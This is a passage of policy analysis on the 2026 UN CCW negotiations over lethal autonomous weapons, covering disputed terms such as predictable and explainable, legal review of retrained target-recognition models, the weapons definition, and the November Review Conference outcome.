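The draft the chair circulated on 7 July restored all four words. The revision of 3 September, the second-to-last day of the group's mandate, dropped "explainable" but kept the other three in a paragraph about ensuring that people can understand what the weapons can do.

The United States said that afternoon that it would prefer to delete the provision containing them. It had long-standing concerns about the terminology but was willing to keep working on the concepts if others insisted. The American delegate also argued that this paragraph and the two after it, which dealt with bias, no longer made clear that such measures exist to promote compliance with IHL. Israel supported deletion. It objected to "traceable" in particular and said it was unclear what standards the words set or how they related to IHL.

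Israel was right that the standards were vague. Without a definition, one state could call a weapon predictable because it stays inside its area, and another because testers have measured its errors for fifty types of vehicle. But vagueness is also a reason to define the words, as Nottingham had just done, and other terms in the same list of measures were hardly more precise.

Türkiye objected to the placement of "adequately" in the revision, which qualified "reliable" but not "predictable". The Turkish delegate said that absolute predictability is not a realistic standard for learning systems, and that nobody could guarantee it for any complex system or for a human operator. Türkiye asked for a qualifier such as "adequately", "reasonably", "sufficiently" or "to the extent feasible".

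Test results on recognition models support Türkiye's premise. Pakistan, which defended the provision, agreed that absolute predictability could not be achieved and was open to adding a qualifier.

The choice of qualifier matters a good deal. "Adequately" ties the standard to the task, so a weapon for a busy road would need better predictions of its behaviour than one for the open sea, whereas "to the extent feasible" ties it to what engineers can achieve. Under that second wording, if nobody could foresee how a model would behave in a town at dusk, the weapon's owner could say that prediction was not feasible and use it there anyway. Sri Lanka objected on similar grounds to "as feasible" in a neighbouring paragraph on human judgment, fearing that the words would turn a legal duty into an operational preference.

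Switzerland argued most directly for keeping the provision, asking how anyone could comply with IHL, for instance in assessing collateral damage, without being able to predict a weapon's effects. Pakistan added that people cannot hold anyone accountable for a strike they cannot trace. Ireland, Panama, Austria, Belgium and Peru also opposed deletion, and most offered to adjust the language. Ireland wanted to keep the concepts in some form so that later negotiators could take them up.

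Several of these states were willing to tie the measures more closely to IHL, as the United States wanted. Switzerland accepted the idea but pointed out that the paragraph said only "should", which left room for measures with other purposes. The Patriot shootdowns of 2003 illustrate why such measures are useful. Killing an allied pilot by mistake does not normally violate IHL, so a state that tested its weapons only for compliance might never check how often they misidentify friendly aircraft as targets.

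### What "explainable" would have added

Pakistan, Austria, Peru and Chile regretted the deletion of "explainable", but no state walked out over it. Peru said it would want the word back if others reopened the provision to delete more. Stop Killer Robots saw no reason for the change and considered explainability one of the measures that ensure people understand how a system functions.

The loss may be smaller than it looks, depending on what the word would have meant. If it had required that users be able to learn why the weapon matched a particular object, hardly any learned target profile could truly have complied. Manufacturers might then have supplied neat but unreliable saliency maps, and reviewers might have accepted them as explanations.

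The term "explainability" would have been useful under Nottingham's looser definition. Understanding how a model performs in foreseeable conditions largely means knowing where it fails, and a page for the operator can partly cover that. States could ask for this without using the contested term by requiring whoever fields a weapon to investigate known errors, look for misleading patterns in the training data and tell users what they found.

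*Menschliche Kontrolle beim Einsatz letaler autonomer Waffensysteme* (Deutscher Bundestag, 2026), which the German parliament's research service completed in November, lists information about and understanding of the system as one criterion for effective human control and predictability as another.

### Who reviews a retrained model

The dispute over modifications got less attention than the four words, though it may affect learned profiles more. The September revision still contained a separate provision on reviewing modified weapons, which the United States said it could not accept. Russia also called for deleting wording in the paragraph on legal reviews, arguing that it was redundant.

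Britain objected to the drafting. The provision's test was whether the *modification* complied with IHL, and Britain thought it should be whether the modified weapon could still be used in compliance with IHL. This distinction fits machine learning well, because a new set of learned numbers cannot itself comply with the law or break it. Compliance depends on where the retrained weapon can be used and what it will hit there.

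Brazil, which considered the provision absolutely central, recalled that the United States had once suggested alternative wording about substantial changes to the circumstances in which a weapon can lawfully be used. That test would work better than most for retrained models because lawyers would have something specific to decide. For example, a version that learns to recognise tanks in snow might widen those circumstances, and one that starts to confuse tractors with tanks would narrow them.

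Because Türkiye has not joined Additional Protocol I, it resisted language on legal reviews taken directly from that treaty and asked for the words "as appropriate". The chair had already added that states act in accordance with their obligations under applicable international law, and Panama thought this wording was enough. India wanted it to say "existing" obligations. With such a qualifier, a state outside the protocol that reviews its weapons only as a matter of policy takes on no new duty to review an update.

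States were closer together on testing and on data. Russia proposed shorter wording under which states would test a weapon's performance "in the expected operational environments", according to the transcript. That phrase is valuable for recognition models because it rules out testing only on the contractor's own training ground. The provisions on bias in the December text covered bias in data sets. Britain, Switzerland and Belgium worried that the words "as feasible" weakened the duty in these provisions, while the United States disliked the older wording, "as far as possible", even more. The chair dropped both qualifiers for the time being because "should" already made the measures voluntary.

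Another paragraph would have had states take the prohibitions and measures into account when they design and develop a weapon. Russia called it redundant. Brazil replied that the design phase lays the groundwork for complying with everything else, and Mexico would not accept any weakening of the text. Brazil is right about learned profiles, because they take shape during development.

### Choosing within a class of targets

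These measures apply only to weapons that meet the group's definition. A state could avoid them by arguing that a commander who selects "tanks" has already chosen the targets, and that the weapon merely carries out the decision. By that argument, few weapons with a learned target profile would count as autonomous.

The adopted definition covers a combination of weapons and technological components that is "capable of identifying, selecting, and engaging a target" without intervention by its operator and with loss of life as the result (quoted in Aurel Sari, *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems*, EJIL: Talk!, 2026). Shortly before the group adopted its report on 4 September, the chair put on record how delegations had understood this definition. According to the United Nations transcript, it depends on what a system can do, regardless of the purpose of its design or its primary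 function. The group had considered proposals based on those two criteria but adopted none.

The chair then distinguished two ways of describing targets. In the first, the people planning or carrying out the attack choose a specific group, such as a particular formation they have identified. In the second, they name a class of target, and the system determines which objects within it to identify, select and engage. A weapon used in the second way still meets the definition, so a drone sent to find tanks in a valley is an autonomous weapon system even if a person chose the target class, the place and the time.

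A drone sent against six tanks that scouts have seen at a crossroads is a harder case. The chair's distinction seems to leave room for treating it differently, but the drone may still need its model to find those six tanks. If they drive off and two combine harvesters stop at the crossroads, the model's tendency to mistake harvesters for tanks matters as much as it would in the valley. States that want to exempt attacks on specific groups of targets should at least ask how the weapon determines that it has found the right group.

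Sari expects the definition to cause further disputes. Earlier drafts required the components to be "functionally integrated", while the final version requires only that they be "operating together". The chair thought the meaning was the same, but Sari doubts this because in a network of sensors and weapons, the combination that carries out an attack can change from moment to moment. Components that only *may* contribute to such an attack might then need a legal review. This could be an advantage for recognition software. If a model runs on a reconnaissance aircraft and passes its matches to a separate missile battery, retraining the model would count as a change to the weapon system, even though the battery stays the same.

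### The report that states adopted

The Dutch foreign minister announced that 128 states had reached consensus, according to The Express Tribune's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026). Press reports say that the last session also removed "predictable" and "reliable". The chair's summary for the Review Conference's preparatory committee a few days later fits those reports. In the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, another machine-made transcript, the chair describes risk-reduction measures based on a requirement that people can understand the weapons' use and anticipated effects in different circumstances. That description uses none of the four words, though a short summary could easily omit a word that the report keeps.

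If the press reports are right, states kept the aim that commanders understand a weapon's anticipated effects but removed the properties that could be used to check whether they do. A commander could be said to understand those effects after reading a page of test results or attending a morning's briefing. The requirement still has some value, because a state that fields a recognition model without testing it in conditions like the intended ones would struggle to claim that anyone understands its effects there.

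The provision on mission parameters remained in some form until the last day. Türkiye stated for the record that it understands this provision to allow autonomous functions within parameters that a human authorised beforehand, including for navigation and self-protection. It added that the references to human judgment and control create no new legal standards and do not require constant direct control, and that nothing in the report obliges states to share source code or training data. The last reservation is understandable because an enemy could use a training set to design better decoys, but it would leave foreign governments to rely on a state's own account of what its model has learned.

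Austria told the preparatory committee that the result fell well below expectations, with important paragraphs deleted and a few delegations demanding fundamental changes at the last minute. The deletions included a paragraph in the December text under which states would not make, buy, stockpile or transfer weapons that cannot be used lawfully. Before the final evening, Norway had called the draft perhaps the only compromise the group could hope to reach and said that it would need correcting later. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) describes the report as a sufficient foundation for negotiating a treaty, though one that did not fully reflect the progress made.

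*Human Responsibility and Accountability* (Horan, Ellison and Spangenberg, 2026), a study for a think tank in The Hague, finds that the adopted framework places few direct obligations on the companies that develop autonomous capabilities. It calls for continuous legal review of materially modified systems and for stronger technical standards. The scarcity of direct obligations matters for learned profiles because contractors often hold the training data.

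### The Review Conference of November 2026

The expert group, which could only make recommendations, asked the CCW's Review Conference, held in Geneva from 16 to 20 November, to endorse its report and decide what should happen next. Austria wanted a mandate to negotiate a treaty and warned that further discussion without one would not settle the open questions. Russia saw no convincing case for new restrictions. It described human control as important for complying with IHL but wanted each state to choose the forms and methods of that control. Under that approach, one army could require error rates for every type of vehicle while another accepted an overall score, and both could say that they had kept control.

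In October, Elmer Schialer of Peru, who was to chair the committee responsible, proposed that states negotiate a "draft protocol" by 2028, with fifteen days of talks in each of the two years. A protocol would bind the states that joined it. A group of seven countries had wanted the talks to finish a year sooner, according to Løvold (2026) in *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*. On 29 October, 163 countries voted for a UN resolution that Løvold cites as evidence of broad support for international controls. Halfway through the conference, 98 states backed a legally binding instrument, according to Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*.

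That was not enough, because the forum decides by consensus. JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) attributes the failure to agree on a treaty mandate to opposition from the United States and Russia. The conference instead had the expert group keep working on an instrument until 2028. It left the group to recommend whether the instrument would be binding, according to the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞's *自律型兵器、法的拘束力ある規制の交渉入りに合意できず 28年までルールの文書づくり続く* (2026).

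The group can therefore take up the four words again. Ireland and Germany had accepted deletions in September partly because they expected to return to the deleted subjects in later negotiations. But the states that objected to the words will also take part, and they can block both the wording and a recommendation to make it binding.
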